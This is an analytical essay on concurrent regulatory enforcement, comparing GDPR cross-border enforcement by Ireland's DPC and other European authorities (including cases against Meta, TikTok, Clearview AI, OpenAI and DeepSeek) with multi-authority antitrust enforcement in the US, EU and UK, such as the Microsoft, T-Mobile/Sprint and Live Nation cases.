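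The DPC has defended its record by pointing to how much the other authorities accepted. Its *Inquiry into Meta Platforms Ireland Limited* stresses that only ten of the 47 authorities objected to its wider findings on Facebook and Instagram, and that the EDPB rejected many of their objections. The EDPB also upheld the DPC's finding that Meta had failed to tell users clearly how it used their data. All this is true, but the DPC lost on other points, including whether Meta's advertising was legal, which was the main subject of the complaints.

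The override may also affect cases that never go to a vote. A lead authority that has lost several votes has good reason to propose a fine that its colleagues will accept. The DPC fined LinkedIn €310 million in 2024 and TikTok €530 million in 2025, both without a vote. But these cases differed from the earlier ones and the DPC's leadership had changed, so the larger proposals can't be confidently attributed to the override.

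### Cases with no draft

The system's weakness is that other authorities can object only to a draft decision, and a case can stall before there is one. The DPC had 53 cross-border inquiries open at the end of 2025 and had finished one large one that year, into TikTok. As lead authority it received 315 valid cross-border complaints and concluded 208, so its backlog grew. Of those 208, 163 ended in an amicable resolution and six in a decision. An amicable resolution may satisfy someone who complained about a missing copy of their data, but it doesn't establish whether the company treats millions of other people the same way.

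One open inquiry shows how long other authorities can wait for a draft decision. In 2018 a user asked Meta for information it held about them in internal databases, and Meta refused. The DPC sent the parties a preliminary draft in October 2025, and Meta asked an Irish court to review it in December. By then, more than seven years after the request, the DPC had still not issued the later draft that other authorities can object to.

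National courts can also hold up a case before that stage. The DPC opened its inquiry into Meta's data transfers in August 2020, and Ireland's High Court then suspended it until May 2021. This delay happened because every European complaint about those transfers depended on proceedings in one country. Capture or weak enforcement did not cause it, since the DPC was willing to proceed.

Resources probably matter too. The DPC received 45% more new cases of all kinds in 2025 than in 2024, and it also received 1,015 requests for assistance from other European regulators. Its national budget, which paid for supervising companies with users throughout Europe, rose by less than 4%, to €29 million.

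The deadlines in Regulation 2025/2518, which the EU adopted in November 2025, should help. A lead authority will normally have 15 months to produce a draft, with up to 12 more for complex cases, or 12 months under a simpler procedure for routine cases. It will also have to send the other authorities an early summary of the main issues, so they can challenge a narrow investigation before it is complete. The draft in the Instagram case came in April 2022. If the 15 months had run from the complaint's arrival in Dublin, it would have been due in August 2019, or in August 2020 with the longest extension.

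These rules apply from 2 April 2027, and the value of their deadlines depends on the remedy for missing them. Complainants can already sue an authority that doesn't deal with their complaint, but only in that authority's own country. In 2023, noyb brought a related kind of case, asking the Irish High Court to review the DPC's alleged failure to investigate parts of noyb's complaints about Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The DPC opposed the case on every ground. In January 2025, noyb withdrew it and agreed to pay part of the DPC's costs.

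### Norway's urgent ban

Article 66 lets other authorities act without waiting for the lead authority in exceptional circumstances, when they see an urgent need to protect people's rights. An authority's measures apply only in its own territory and last no more than three months. It can ask the EDPB to make them final across the European Economic Area, and the board then has two weeks to decide by simple majority. Any authority can also ask for an urgent ruling because the lead authority has failed to act, but it must still show that the matter is urgent.

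Norway used this power against Meta on 14 July 2023. The EDPB had ruled in December 2022 that Meta could not rely on its contract with users for behavioural advertising, and the DPC had given the company three months to comply. Meta switched its legal basis to its own "legitimate interests" and continued the advertising. The Norwegian authority banned Meta from using either basis for behavioural advertising to users in Norway. When Meta didn't comply, the authority fined it one million kroner a day, roughly €90,000, from mid-August. Meta asked an Oslo court to stop the ban and lost.

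Norway then asked the EDPB for a permanent ban throughout the European Economic Area. The board agreed on 27 October and gave the DPC two weeks to impose it, which the DPC did on 10 November. Norway is outside the EU and is one of the few EDPB members without a vote, but it had set the area-wide ban in motion in 15 weeks.

Norway could move fast because the Irish inquiry and the EDPB's ruling had already established how the advertising worked and why the contract argument failed. Without those findings, a concerned authority would have found it much harder to prove both a violation and urgency within three months. Hamburg's authority faced this difficulty in 2021, when it banned Facebook from using the data of German WhatsApp users and asked the EDPB to extend the ban. The board refused because Hamburg had not shown enough evidence of an infringement or of urgency, and asked the DPC to investigate.

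Article 66 is therefore a useful backup when a lead authority is slow to act on a known violation, but it is much less useful when the authority has never looked for violations.

### Investigations that are too narrow

A lead authority can also produce a draft on time and leave out the most important question. In the Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp cases of December 2022, the EDPB told the DPC to open new investigations into whether the companies were using especially sensitive data, such as information about health or political opinions. The DPC refused and sued, arguing that the EDPB had no general power to supervise national authorities and could not order an "open-ended and speculative investigation".

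The EU's General Court ruled against the DPC on 29 January 2025 in *Data Protection Commission v European Data Protection Board* (2025). According to the DPC's annual report, the court held that an objection to a draft decision may concern the scope of the investigation as well as its conclusions. The EDPB may therefore order a lead authority to widen its analysis, investigate further if necessary and circulate another draft. Without that power, a lead authority could have protected a weak decision by never collecting the evidence against it.

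But the lead authority still investigates, and more than two years passed between the EDPB's order and the court's ruling that the order was lawful. The EDPB can also use this power only after the lead authority has written a draft decision that others can object to.

The EDPB can also have difficulty getting evidence. In September 2022 its secretariat asked the DPC for about twenty documents from the Instagram inquiry, including letters to Meta and the inquiry reports, to help it judge complaints about the investigation's scope and conduct. The DPC declined, although it had supplied extra documents in the WhatsApp case a year earlier. It said the material already provided was enough, and worried that the EDPB might rely on documents that had never formed part of an allegation against Meta. It added that it would provide anything the board itself considered necessary. The DPC's concern for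 fairness was reasonable, but its response also shows how much the EDPB depends on the DPC for the evidence it needs to check the DPC's work.

The TikTok case is a clearer example of a common-cause failure. The DPC was investigating whether the company's staff in China had access to European users' data. TikTok said that its staff there could view some of the data remotely but that none was stored on servers in China. The DPC prepared its draft on that basis and sent it to the other authorities. In April 2025 TikTok told the DPC that it had discovered in February that some of the data had been stored on servers in China.

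Several dozen authorities were entitled to examine the draft, but none exposed the false statement. They had no independent view of TikTok's servers, and TikTok itself disclosed the truth. The DPC opened a second inquiry in July and inspected the company's offices in November, a kind of independent check that a vote on a draft cannot provide.

### The courts after the vote

A stricter decision has little practical effect until it survives an appeal. In Ireland a court must confirm each fine before the DPC can collect it. In 2025 the DPC imposed fines of more than €530 million and collected €125,000, all of it from an education body in Dublin. Courts can also suspend the DPC's orders. In November 2025 the High Court suspended orders requiring TikTok to change or stop its data transfers to China, on condition that TikTok gave users more information about the transfers. TikTok had argued that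 compliance would cost billions of dollars and require irreversible changes. The DPC appealed, and the following month the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case.

Companies now have a second court in which to challenge an override. WhatsApp had contested the EDPB's 2021 ruling before the General Court, which decided in December 2022 that a company could challenge only the lead authority's final decision, in that authority's national courts. On 10 February 2026, in case C-97/23 P, the Court of Justice disagreed. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *GDPR* (2026), the EDPB's ruling bound the DPC to find certain infringements and left it no discretion, so the ruling directly changed WhatsApp's legal position. The General Court must now decide whether the EDPB's ruling was correct, more than four years after the fine.

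When the EDPB overrules a more cautious lead authority, a company can now ask an EU court to review the board's reasoning directly, which gives it better protection against a mistaken majority. But two courts may then be working on the same dispute. Meta had already asked the Irish courts to postpone one of its appeals until the EU courts had dealt with the WhatsApp case. The High Court agreed, but the Court of Appeal reversed that decision in May 2025, partly because the issues were not identical.

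### Proposals for a central authority

Some officials would give the largest cases to a European body. Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the European Commission, warned in December 2021 that if national authorities failed to make enforcement effective, any reform would move towards centralisation. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees how EU institutions use personal data, called in June 2022 for a pan-European model of enforcement. Regulation 2025/2518 instead kept the national lead authorities.

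A central authority would have a European budget, and a company's choice of headquarters would no longer determine its regulator. But if the authority had sole power over the largest companies, jurisdiction would again be exclusive. In the four Meta cases, if nobody could have overruled the DPC, the fines would have totalled at most €109 million and Meta would have kept its contract argument. A central authority might be stricter than the DPC, but no other authority could correct it if it made a similar mistake.

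A central backup authority would fit the evidence better. The lead authority would keep its cases and the other authorities would keep their right to object, but a European body could take over a case if the lead missed its deadline for a draft decision. Such deadlines apply from 2027. The American deposit insurer already has a similar power over banks. The European body would need its own investigators and the right to inspect companies. The EDPB has neither, so its secretariat had to ask the DPC for the Instagram letters.

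## European cases that fell outside the lead-authority system

On the same day, noyb filed similar complaints about Instagram in Belgium and Google in France. The Belgian authority sent the Instagram case to the Irish authority, where it took four years and seven months. The French authority, the CNIL, kept the Google case and fined the company €50 million on 21 January 2019, less than eight months after the complaint.

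The CNIL could act alone because it found that Google had no main establishment in the EU at the time. Google had its European headquarters in Dublin, but the Irish company did not decide how Google used the data in question. A company without a main establishment in the EU has no lead authority, so every national authority can enforce the GDPR against it on its own territory. The lead-authority system also does not cover cookie rules, competition law or companies with no EU office. These exceptions allow a rough comparison between enforcement by a lead authority and concurrent enforcement of similar rules.

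Lokke Moerel (2019), in *GDPR: What Happened To One-Stop-Shop Enforcement?*, argued that the CNIL had misread the GDPR, which normally treats a company's central administration in the EU as its main establishment. American companies usually decide in America how to use data. If a European headquarters had to make those decisions to count as the main establishment, hardly any of these companies would have a lead authority, and each could face a separate fine from every country, up to the legal maximum each time. Moerel thought the test should be whether the headquarters has the corporate power to make the other European offices comply.

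France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, upheld the fine in June 2020. It found that Google's Irish company had neither controlled the other European subsidiaries nor made the decisions about data, so Google would probably have failed Moerel's test too. Google made the Irish company responsible for European users' data the day after the fine, so later cases went to the Irish regulator.

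The €50 million fine was more than the DPC first proposed for either Facebook or Instagram, but much less than the other authorities eventually made it impose.

### Cookie fines

Cookies are small files that websites store on a visitor's device, often to track people for advertising. The rule that visitors must consent to them comes from the ePrivacy Directive of 2002, which has no lead authority. Each country enforces its own version. These are the CNIL's largest fines under the French version from 2020 to 2025:

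| Date | Company | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Google | €100 million |
| December 2020 | Amazon | €35 million |
| December 2021 | Google | €150 million |
| December 2021 | Facebook | €60 million |
| December 2022 | Microsoft | €60 million |
| November 2024 | Orange | €50 million |
| September 2025 | Google | €325 million |
| September 2025 | Shein | €150 million |

The first Google case took about nine months. In March 2020 the CNIL found that Google's French site placed advertising cookies before visitors had consented. The Conseil d'État upheld the resulting fine in January 2022 and confirmed that the one-stop-shop does not cover cookies. In 2021 the CNIL fined Google and Facebook for making cookies harder to refuse than to accept. Those fines led Google to add a "reject all" button a few months later, first in France and then in the rest of Europe.

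When the CNIL fined Facebook, the Irish case about the company's advertising was in its fourth year. The CNIL's investigation was easier, because anyone with a browser can see which cookies a site places, whereas finding out what a company does with data on its own servers requires its cooperation or an inspection. Concurrent enforcement can also be slow. Google's €325 million fine was partly for advertisements it had placed among users' Gmail messages, which noyb had complained about three years earlier.

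Amazon has been fined both under the lead-authority system and outside it. Luxembourg, its lead authority under the GDPR, fined it €746 million in 2021. According to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, a court annulled that fine in March 2026 because the regulator had not considered whether Amazon was negligent, although the court agreed that Amazon had broken the law. In 2022, Amazon lost its appeal against France's €35 million cookie fine.

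### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American company, collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet and sells police forces a tool for searching them. It has no EU establishment, so several authorities acted separately. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not complied with its order, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024, bringing the total to about €96 million. Britain, which had left the EU, also fined Clearview about £7.5 million. A tribunal cancelled that fine in 2023, but a higher one revived the case in 2025.

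Clearview is not known to have paid any of these fines. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers, arguing that the authorities had found no way to enforce their decisions.

Concurrent jurisdiction left every authority free to act against Clearview, and the authorities agreed that the company had broken the law. The later fines added little because Clearview had no European assets to seize and no European business to lose. A lead authority would have faced the same obstacle. Action by a regulator with a different kind of power, such as an American one that could reach the company's bank accounts, would have been more useful than a fifth European fine.

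### Italy and ChatGPT

OpenAI also had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) recounts that a fault on 20 March 2023 let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked Italian users.

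The Garante suspended the ban on 11 April and ordered OpenAI to make several changes. ChatGPT returned to Italy at the end of that month, with clearer privacy information and a form Europeans could use to object to OpenAI training its models on their data. The Garante obtained these changes within six weeks of the leak, without any other authority's agreement.

The Garante's attempt to punish OpenAI went much worse. OpenAI had set up an Irish company on 24 March 2023, four days after the leak. The Garante opened formal proceedings on 26 January 2024, and on 15 February the DPC recognised the Irish company as OpenAI's EU establishment. The Garante then sent the DPC the violations it thought were continuing and kept those it considered finished, including OpenAI's failure to report the leak to it. On 2 November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month public information campaign.

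A Rome court suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the whole decision because the Garante no longer had jurisdiction. The court did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law.

The judgment, Tribunale di Roma (2026), relies on a 2019 EDPB opinion. Under that opinion, if a company creates its main EU establishment during an investigation, the case moves to the authority there unless another authority has already reached a final decision. The Garante had opened its case lawfully, but the DPC became the lead authority almost nine months before the fine.

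The Garante argued that the opinion covered only continuing violations. The judge replied that the EDPB had described the problem as arising "mainly" with such violations, which implies that it can also arise with finished ones. Under the Garante's distinction, a court would also have to study the violations before deciding which authority had jurisdiction, and one case could be split between several authorities. The judge noted that other authorities investigating OpenAI had handed their files to Ireland.

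Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, object that the court took the OpenAI case away from Italy without showing that Ireland could take it over. A lead authority has jurisdiction because the company is established in its country, and OpenAI had no Irish establishment when it failed to report the leak. They doubt that Ireland can punish conduct that ended before OpenAI was established there. If they are right, no authority in Europe can punish it, and a company could launch a product first, then avoid a fine by setting up an Irish office once one seemed likely.

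The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), thinks the case has simply moved to the DPC, which will presumably deal with the alleged violations. That is plausible for violations that continued after February 2024, but less so for the unreported leak. The court offered one possible solution by accepting that a national authority may act if the lead authority decides not to handle a case.

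A single judge in a court of first instance issued this ruling. As of June 2026, the Garante could still appeal to Italy's supreme court, according to PPC Land. An Italian court could also ask the EU's Court of Justice how to treat violations that ended before a company had an EU establishment.

Until a higher court settles the question, the timing of a final decision matters a great deal. The CNIL finished its Google case one day before Google's Irish company took over. If the CNIL had taken a few weeks longer, Google could have made the argument that later succeeded in Rome.

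### DeepSeek and other chatbots

The Garante moved even faster against DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that became popular in January 2025. It asked the companies behind DeepSeek for information on 28 January. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data.

Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened its own case that June over DeepSeek's weak warnings about false answers. It closed the case about six months later, after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings. DeepSeek had denied being subject to EU privacy law, but it cooperated with this second regulator on a different issue.

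Christakis and Monga report that by June 2026 a dozen European authorities were investigating DeepSeek in parallel. They point out that, under the Rome court's reasoning, DeepSeek could halt all these cases by opening an EU office and having it recognised before any authority reached a final decision.

The Garante has continued to fine chatbot companies since the Rome ruling. In July 2026 it fined the American operator of Character.AI €158,000, partly for naming an EU representative late, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI: sanzione Garante Privacy per Character.AI* (2026). Only companies with no EU establishment have to name a representative, so Character.AI presumably had no lead authority either.

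### Why the comparison is rough

These cases suggest that concurrent authorities can start sooner than a lead authority, but other differences could explain part of the gap. Cookie law is narrower than the GDPR, and its violations are easier to see. A French or Italian order protects people in one country, while an Irish decision has to satisfy authorities throughout the European Economic Area. Unlike Clearview, OpenAI and Google wanted European customers, so they had reason to cooperate.

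The regulators also differ. Most of the fast cases come from France and Italy, whose authorities might have been quick as lead authorities too. An authority that lacks staff can make little use of its legal power to act alone. Portugal's authority has the same GDPR powers over companies with no EU establishment, but in 2025 it opened 3,201 cases of all kinds and issued two fines, totalling €47,000, as PPC Land reports.

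The selection of cases probably also favours concurrent enforcement. The press reports bans and large fines, but usually not investigations that a national authority quietly abandons. By contrast, the EDPB publishes its disputes with Ireland in detail.

A lead authority can also act early. On 4 December 2026, the Data Protection Commission (DPC) announced in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) that several technology companies had dropped plans to train AI models on people's private messages, after it had raised concerns with them over the preceding weeks. If the companies keep their word, people throughout Europe will benefit before any harm occurs, which a fine could not achieve. But the DPC did not name the companies, and informal commitments leave other authorities with no draft decision to object to.

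The evidence for concurrent enforcement is strongest for urgent intervention and much weaker for punishment. Italy's regulator got ChatGPT changed within weeks, but its fine did not stand, and the many fines against Clearview remain uncollected.

### A competition authority applies the GDPR

In February 2019 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, ordered Facebook to stop combining users' data from Instagram, WhatsApp and other websites without their free consent. It argued that Facebook was abusing its dominant position by imposing terms that users could not realistically refuse, and it relied partly on the GDPR to show that those terms were unfair. The company, now called Meta, replied that judging GDPR compliance was a matter for its lead authority in Ireland.

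The dispute reached the Court of Justice as *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*, case C-252/21. On 4 July 2023 the court held that a competition authority may examine whether a company complies with the GDPR when this is necessary to establish an abuse of dominance. The competition authority must cooperate with the data protection authorities and does not take over their role.

An Italian supreme court ruling, Corte di Cassazione (2026), sets out what this duty involves. The competition authority must first check whether a data protection authority or the Court of Justice has already ruled on the same or similar conduct. If so, it can't depart from that ruling on the GDPR, though it can draw its own conclusions under competition law. If a data protection authority is still investigating, or if none is but the competition authority suspects a violation, it must consult the data protection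 authorities and may have to wait for their decision. It can go ahead alone if they don't object or don't reply within a reasonable time.

These rules make a competition authority a good backup for a privacy regulator that never acts. The Bundeskartellamt contacted the Irish and German privacy authorities before its decision, and they said they were not investigating similar facts. But the rules offer less protection if the privacy regulator has investigated and reached the wrong answer, because the competition authority has to accept that answer.

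The German case also helped privacy enforcement directly. The Court of Justice ruled that Meta could not normally justify personalised advertising by its own "legitimate interests". Norway relied partly on this ruling when it issued its urgent ban ten days later. The German case was slow, though. The Bundeskartellamt opened its investigation in 2016, and Meta did not drop its appeal until October 2024.

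### Should legal regimes overlap?

De Hert and Hajduk (2024) argue for such overlap in *EU cross-regime enforcement, redundancy and interdependence*, building on the legal scholar Colin Scott's idea of "extended accountability". In the traditional model, a public body answers to a minister or parliament. Scott argued that this is not enough because power in modern states is too dispersed, and that other bodies with overlapping roles also hold companies and regulators to account. If one fails, another may still demand an explanation. De Hert and Hajduk add that privacy, consumer and competition law all protect individuals by different means, so curbing a dominant company's power can also help its users exercise their privacy rights.

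The traditional objection is that the law should define each authority's powers precisely. Otherwise companies can't tell whose interpretation to follow, enforcement costs more, and authorities may contradict one another. In March 2024, for example, the European Commission began an investigation under the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition-style law for the largest platforms, into Meta's offer of a choice between paying and accepting tracking. Some data protection authorities were already investigating the same offer under the GDPR. De Hert and Hajduk acknowledge that the legal relationship between such cases is unclear. But they point out that authorities' powers can be separated cleanly only if the laws cover separate subjects, and the EU's digital laws do not.

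An Italian case about Telepass, a road-toll company, shows how much harm an unclear boundary between regulators can do. In March 2021 the competition authority fined Telepass €2 million for not properly telling customers who requested car insurance quotes in its app how it would use their data. The authority had consulted the communications and insurance regulators but not the Garante, Italy's data protection regulator. It argued that it didn't have to consult the Garante because consumer law required it to consult only industry regulators, and privacy was not an industry.

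Italy's highest administrative court annulled the fine in January 2024, relying partly on the Court of Justice's ruling in the German case. The supreme court rejected the competition authority's appeal in June 2026. It held that the duty to consult follows from the general EU principle of sincere cooperation, even though no Italian statute spells it out (Sarzana 2026, *Sezioni Unite della Cassazione*). The Garante, also a regulator, had opposed the appeal alongside Telepass.

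The competition authority thus lost its fine for neglecting a duty that the Court of Justice first described two years after the fine. De Hert and Hajduk's proposal would reduce this risk by giving authorities a clear legal procedure for binding decisions, while letting them cooperate informally on guidance. The procedure should include a deadline for replies, so that the consulted authority cannot block a case by staying silent.

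## Antitrust enforcement by several authorities at once

Antitrust law, which Europeans call competition law, bans price-fixing, abuse of monopoly power and mergers that would seriously weaken competition. The United States, the EU and the UK each give several authorities the power to enforce it. American states can keep suing a company after the federal government has settled with it. In the EU, national authorities and the European Commission enforce the same rules, but the Commission can take over a case. British regulators of industries such as water and energy share the powers of the national competition authority, but they have rarely used them.

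### Who reviews a case in Washington

The FTC and the Justice Department divide most civil antitrust cases between them through the clearance process. Only the Justice Department can prosecute crimes such as price-fixing. The FTC can try cases before its own administrative judges.

Companies planning a large merger must notify both the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department and then wait, usually for 30 days. Any time the agencies spend arguing over who should review the deal comes out of that period. In March 2002 their leaders tried to prevent such arguments by dividing whole industries between the two agencies. Senator Ernest Hollings, who had influence over both agencies' budgets, objected to giving the Justice Department all media mergers, and the plan collapsed within months.

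The Justice Department and the FTC can still sue the same company over different conduct. *Live Nation Legal Tracker* (Houghton, 2026) describes two federal cases against the concert company Live Nation. The Justice Department's case was about monopoly. The FTC and seven states sued in September 2025 over hidden fees and claims that the company had let ticket brokers evade its purchase limits, and they continued their case after the Justice Department settled.

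In some industries, another agency also reviews mergers. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), for example, must approve any merger that transfers broadcasting or mobile licences. The Justice Department has to convince a court that a merger would harm competition, whereas the companies have to convince the FCC that it would serve the public interest. Either agency can stop a deal. AT&T gave up its attempt to buy T-Mobile in December 2011, after the Justice Department sued and FCC staff published a critical report.

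Only one federal agency, the Surface Transportation Board, decides railway mergers. In 1996 it approved Union Pacific's purchase of Southern Pacific. The Justice Department had urged the board to refuse but could not sue to stop the deal. The merged network became severely congested in 1997, but that was mostly an operating failure and doesn't settle whether the department was right about competition.

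### The states' right to sue

States can sue under federal antitrust law without permission from either federal agency. In 1988 the FTC allowed the supermarket company American Stores to buy a rival, Lucky Stores, on certain conditions. California sued the day after the FTC gave its final approval. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in 1990 that a state could ask a federal court to break up a completed merger. American Stores later agreed to sell many of its shops in southern California.

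Since 1976, state attorneys general have also been able to sue for triple damages on behalf of their residents. The same law requires the Justice Department to give states its investigative files on request, as far as other laws allow. A state can therefore start with much of the federal government's evidence, so its backup enforcement costs less but is not very independent.

The best tests of state enforcement as a backup to federal enforcement are cases in which the federal government settled and some states kept litigating. These cases are not a random sample, because states accept most federal settlements without publicly contesting them.

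### Microsoft

The Justice Department and 20 states sued Microsoft in 1998 for illegally protecting the monopoly of its Windows operating system. An appeals court upheld the main finding against the company in 2001 but threw out an order to break it up. The Justice Department settled that November, after Microsoft agreed to let computer makers promote rival software and to share technical information that other companies needed to work with Windows. Nine states accepted these terms, while nine others and Washington, D.C., asked for stricter ones.

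The states that refused to join the federal settlement with Microsoft gained little at first. In November 2002 the judge approved that settlement and gave them nearly the same terms. Massachusetts appealed and lost in 2004. Two courts had compared the settlement with the states' alternative and found it adequate, so it is hard to call it a federal failure.

The states contributed more once the settlement was in force. Microsoft was years late with usable versions of the technical documents it had promised. In 2007 several states, including California and New York, asked the court to extend its supervision of the company by five years. The Justice Department opposed this, but in January 2008 the judge granted a two-year extension. Without the states, most of the court's supervision would have ended while Microsoft was still behind on one of its main promises.

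The European Commission also acted on its own, fining Microsoft €497 million in 2004 and ordering it to give makers of rival server software the information they needed. The Commission had its own investigators, received its own complaints, and applied a different law, so it was a more independent check than the American states were.

### T-Mobile and Sprint

T-Mobile and Sprint, then the third and fourth largest American mobile networks, announced their merger in 2018. A group of states led by New York and California sued to stop it in June 2019. Six weeks later the Justice Department approved the merger on the condition that the companies sell Sprint's prepaid business and some radio spectrum to Dish, a satellite television company that was supposed to build a new fourth network.

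The states argued that Dish would be a poor substitute for Sprint. The Justice Department and the FCC told the court they supported the merger. In February 2020 Judge Victor Marrero ruled for the companies, finding that Sprint was too weak to remain a strong competitor and that Dish was likely to succeed. The merger closed that April, more than eight months after the federal settlement.

Judged by that ruling, the states raised a false alarm and delayed a lawful merger. But the case for the federal remedy has since weakened, because the fourth network that the Justice Department relied on did not last. In August and September 2025, Dish's parent company, EchoStar, agreed to sell much of its spectrum to AT&T and SpaceX for about $40 billion, and to rely on AT&T's network to serve its mobile customers. Weak demand was one reason, but the FCC had also been questioning whether EchoStar was using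 its spectrum properly.

The states were therefore probably right about Dish, but this does not prove that they were right about the merger. Sprint might have declined anyway, and nobody can observe the prices customers would have paid if it had stayed independent. The states' suit let a court hear a serious objection, but the judge made the same prediction as the federal agencies.

### Live Nation

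Live Nation promotes concerts, runs venues and owns Ticketmaster. The Justice Department allowed the two companies to merge in 2010, subject to conditions. In 2024, it and many states sued to break them up. The department settled on 9 March 2026, a week into the jury trial.

Under the settlement, Live Nation would keep Ticketmaster but sell 13 venues, limit new exclusive ticketing contracts to four years and cap Ticketmaster's main service fees at 15% at Live Nation's own amphitheatres. It would also set up a $280 million fund for the states' financial claims.

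Thirty-three states and Washington, D.C., continued the trial. On 15 April the jury found for them on every core federal claim. According to Houghton, the jury found that Ticketmaster had illegally monopolised ticketing for major concert venues, that Live Nation had monopolised large amphitheatres, and that artists who wanted to play in those amphitheatres had to use Live Nation as their promoter. The jury put the average overcharge at $1.72 a ticket, or $5.16 once tripled. At the tripled rate, the settlement fund would cover about 54 million tickets.

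The states have won a finding that Live Nation broke the law, a basis for damages and a chance of a break-up, none of which the federal settlement offered. They could still lose all of this, because Live Nation has asked the judge to overturn the verdict, arguing that the states did not prove economic harm to venues (Houghton, 2026, *Live Nations Demands Judge Overturn Monopoly Jury Verdict*). If the verdict stands, the judge could hear arguments about remedies from February 2027, and appeals could last into 2028.

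The Justice Department's main defence is that the settlement would free artists and venues much faster than anything the states could win, an argument summarised in Law360's *DOJ Defends Live Nation Deal As Boosting Competition Sooner*. This is reasonable, since a modest remedy now can be worth more than a break-up several years later. But a judge must decide whether the settlement is in the public interest, and he had not ruled by late November.

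A bipartisan group of attorneys general has asked the judge for details of the negotiations, according to Law360's *AGs Have 'Significant Concerns' With DOJ's Live Nation Deal*. In October, Live Nation disclosed that it had been in contact with the White House before the settlement, including a February call between its chief executive and President Trump. The call is a good reason to want a second enforcer that does not answer to the president, although it does not prove that politics decided the outcome.

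If the verdict survives, the settlement will look like a serious misjudgment, because the Justice Department gave up its claim for a break-up a few weeks before a jury found liability. But the department did not know in March how the jury would decide. The states also benefited from preparing the case with federal lawyers for almost two years. They could take over mid-trial because they were already taking part and had the evidence.

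### Posner's objection

Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge and antitrust scholar, tried and failed to mediate a settlement of the Microsoft case in 1999 and 2000. In *Antitrust in the New Economy* (2001) he proposed taking away the states' power to bring antitrust suits, except where a private company could also sue, for example when suppliers had fixed the prices a state paid. He thought most states lacked the resources for large cases and relied on federal work. In his view, their suits made settlements harder, prolonged uncertainty and raised costs, and state attorneys general were too open to influence from local interests, including the defendant's competitors.

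Some evidence supports him. California and Utah, two of the states that refused to settle with Microsoft, were home to several of its rivals. During the T-Mobile case, Colorado dropped out of the states' suit after Dish promised to keep its wireless headquarters in the state with at least 2,000 employees, a promise that did not benefit mobile customers in other states.

Stephen Calkins, a former general counsel of the FTC, replied in *Perspectives on State and Federal Antitrust Enforcement* (2003) that states have the advantage of knowing local markets and institutions and are good at getting compensation to individuals. This is a strong argument for state suits over local hospitals or supermarkets, but a weaker one for national cases such as Microsoft. In 2007 the Antitrust Modernization Commission, which Congress had set up to review the law, recommended that, outside merger cases, states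 concentrate on local matters, but it did not ask Congress to remove their powers.

States sometimes find national violations themselves. Connecticut began investigating suspicious price rises for generic drugs in 2014 and led 20 states in a price-fixing suit two years later. The Justice Department was investigating the same industry, but Connecticut did not wait for it to finish.

Posner complains that states rely on federal work, and they did in Microsoft and Live Nation. This is a weaker objection to state suits than it seems, because a state that can reuse federal evidence spends less and can start sooner. But the reliance does mean that state suits protect better against a federal government that knows about a violation and accepts a weak settlement than against one that never finds the violation.

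### The EU's network

Until 2004, companies could notify their agreements to the European Commission, and only the Commission could exempt an agreement from the EU's ban on anti-competitive deals. Regulation 1/2003 ended this system and gave the national competition authorities full power to apply the EU rules alongside the Commission. It sets out how they share the work:

1. A national authority tells the Commission when it begins an investigation under EU law, and can tell the other authorities too.
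2. The authorities normally settle any question of who should take the case within two months. A suitable authority is one whose territory the conduct substantially affects, and which can gather the evidence and stop the whole infringement. The Commission is usually best placed if the conduct affects more than three countries.
3. At least 30 days before finding an infringement, the national authority sends the Commission a summary of the case and its proposed decision.
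4. Under Article 11(6), the Commission can open its own proceedings, which removes the national authorities' power to pursue the same case. If one of them is already working on it, the Commission must consult that authority first.

A 2004 notice lists reasons the Commission would take over a case after the first two months, including conflicting decisions, a draft that plainly contradicts settled case law, and undue delay by the national authority. The Commission can therefore take a case from a slow national authority before any draft exists, a remedy for delay that the GDPR's authorities lack.

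When the Commission proposed strengthening national authorities in 2017, it reported that they had made 85% of the more than 1,000 decisions under the EU rules since 2004. It also found that some of them lacked basic tools or were open to political pressure. The 2019 ECN+ directive therefore required every country to guarantee its authority's independence, adequate resources, and effective powers to inspect companies and fine them.

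The system is weakest when the Commission itself handles a case slowly. It opened proceedings over Google's treatment of rival shopping services in November 2010 and fined the company €2.42 billion in June 2017. During those years, no national competition authority could bring the same case. Companies could still sue Google in national courts, but they could not raid its offices or demand its files as a regulator can.

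The Commission can also leave room for a national authority. In November 2020 it began investigating how Amazon chose which sellers' offers to feature, but it excluded Italy, where the national authority was already looking into similar conduct. Amazon wanted the Commission to cover Italy as well and lost in the EU courts. The Italian authority fined Amazon €1.13 billion in 2021, though a court later reduced the fine. The Commission closed its own case in 2022 by accepting promises from Amazon, without a fine. (Separate cases of this kind raise the issue of double punishment.)

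### Britain's little-used powers

The Competition Act 1998 let several British regulators enforce competition law in their industries with the same powers as the Office of Fair Trading, then the main competition authority. According to the National Audit Office's *Review of the UK's Competition Landscape* (2010), the regulators found infringements in 2 of their 36 decisions in the Act's first ten years, while the Office of Fair Trading found them in 24 of 43. Ofcom (the communications regulator) and its predecessor made 23 decisions and found no infringements.

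The comparison is a little unfair to the regulators because their decisions all concerned abuse of a dominant position. Abuse is harder to prove than a cartel because there is no cartel member who might confess in return for leniency. But the regulators did not publicise the leniency policy in their own industries, so they may have missed cartels as well.

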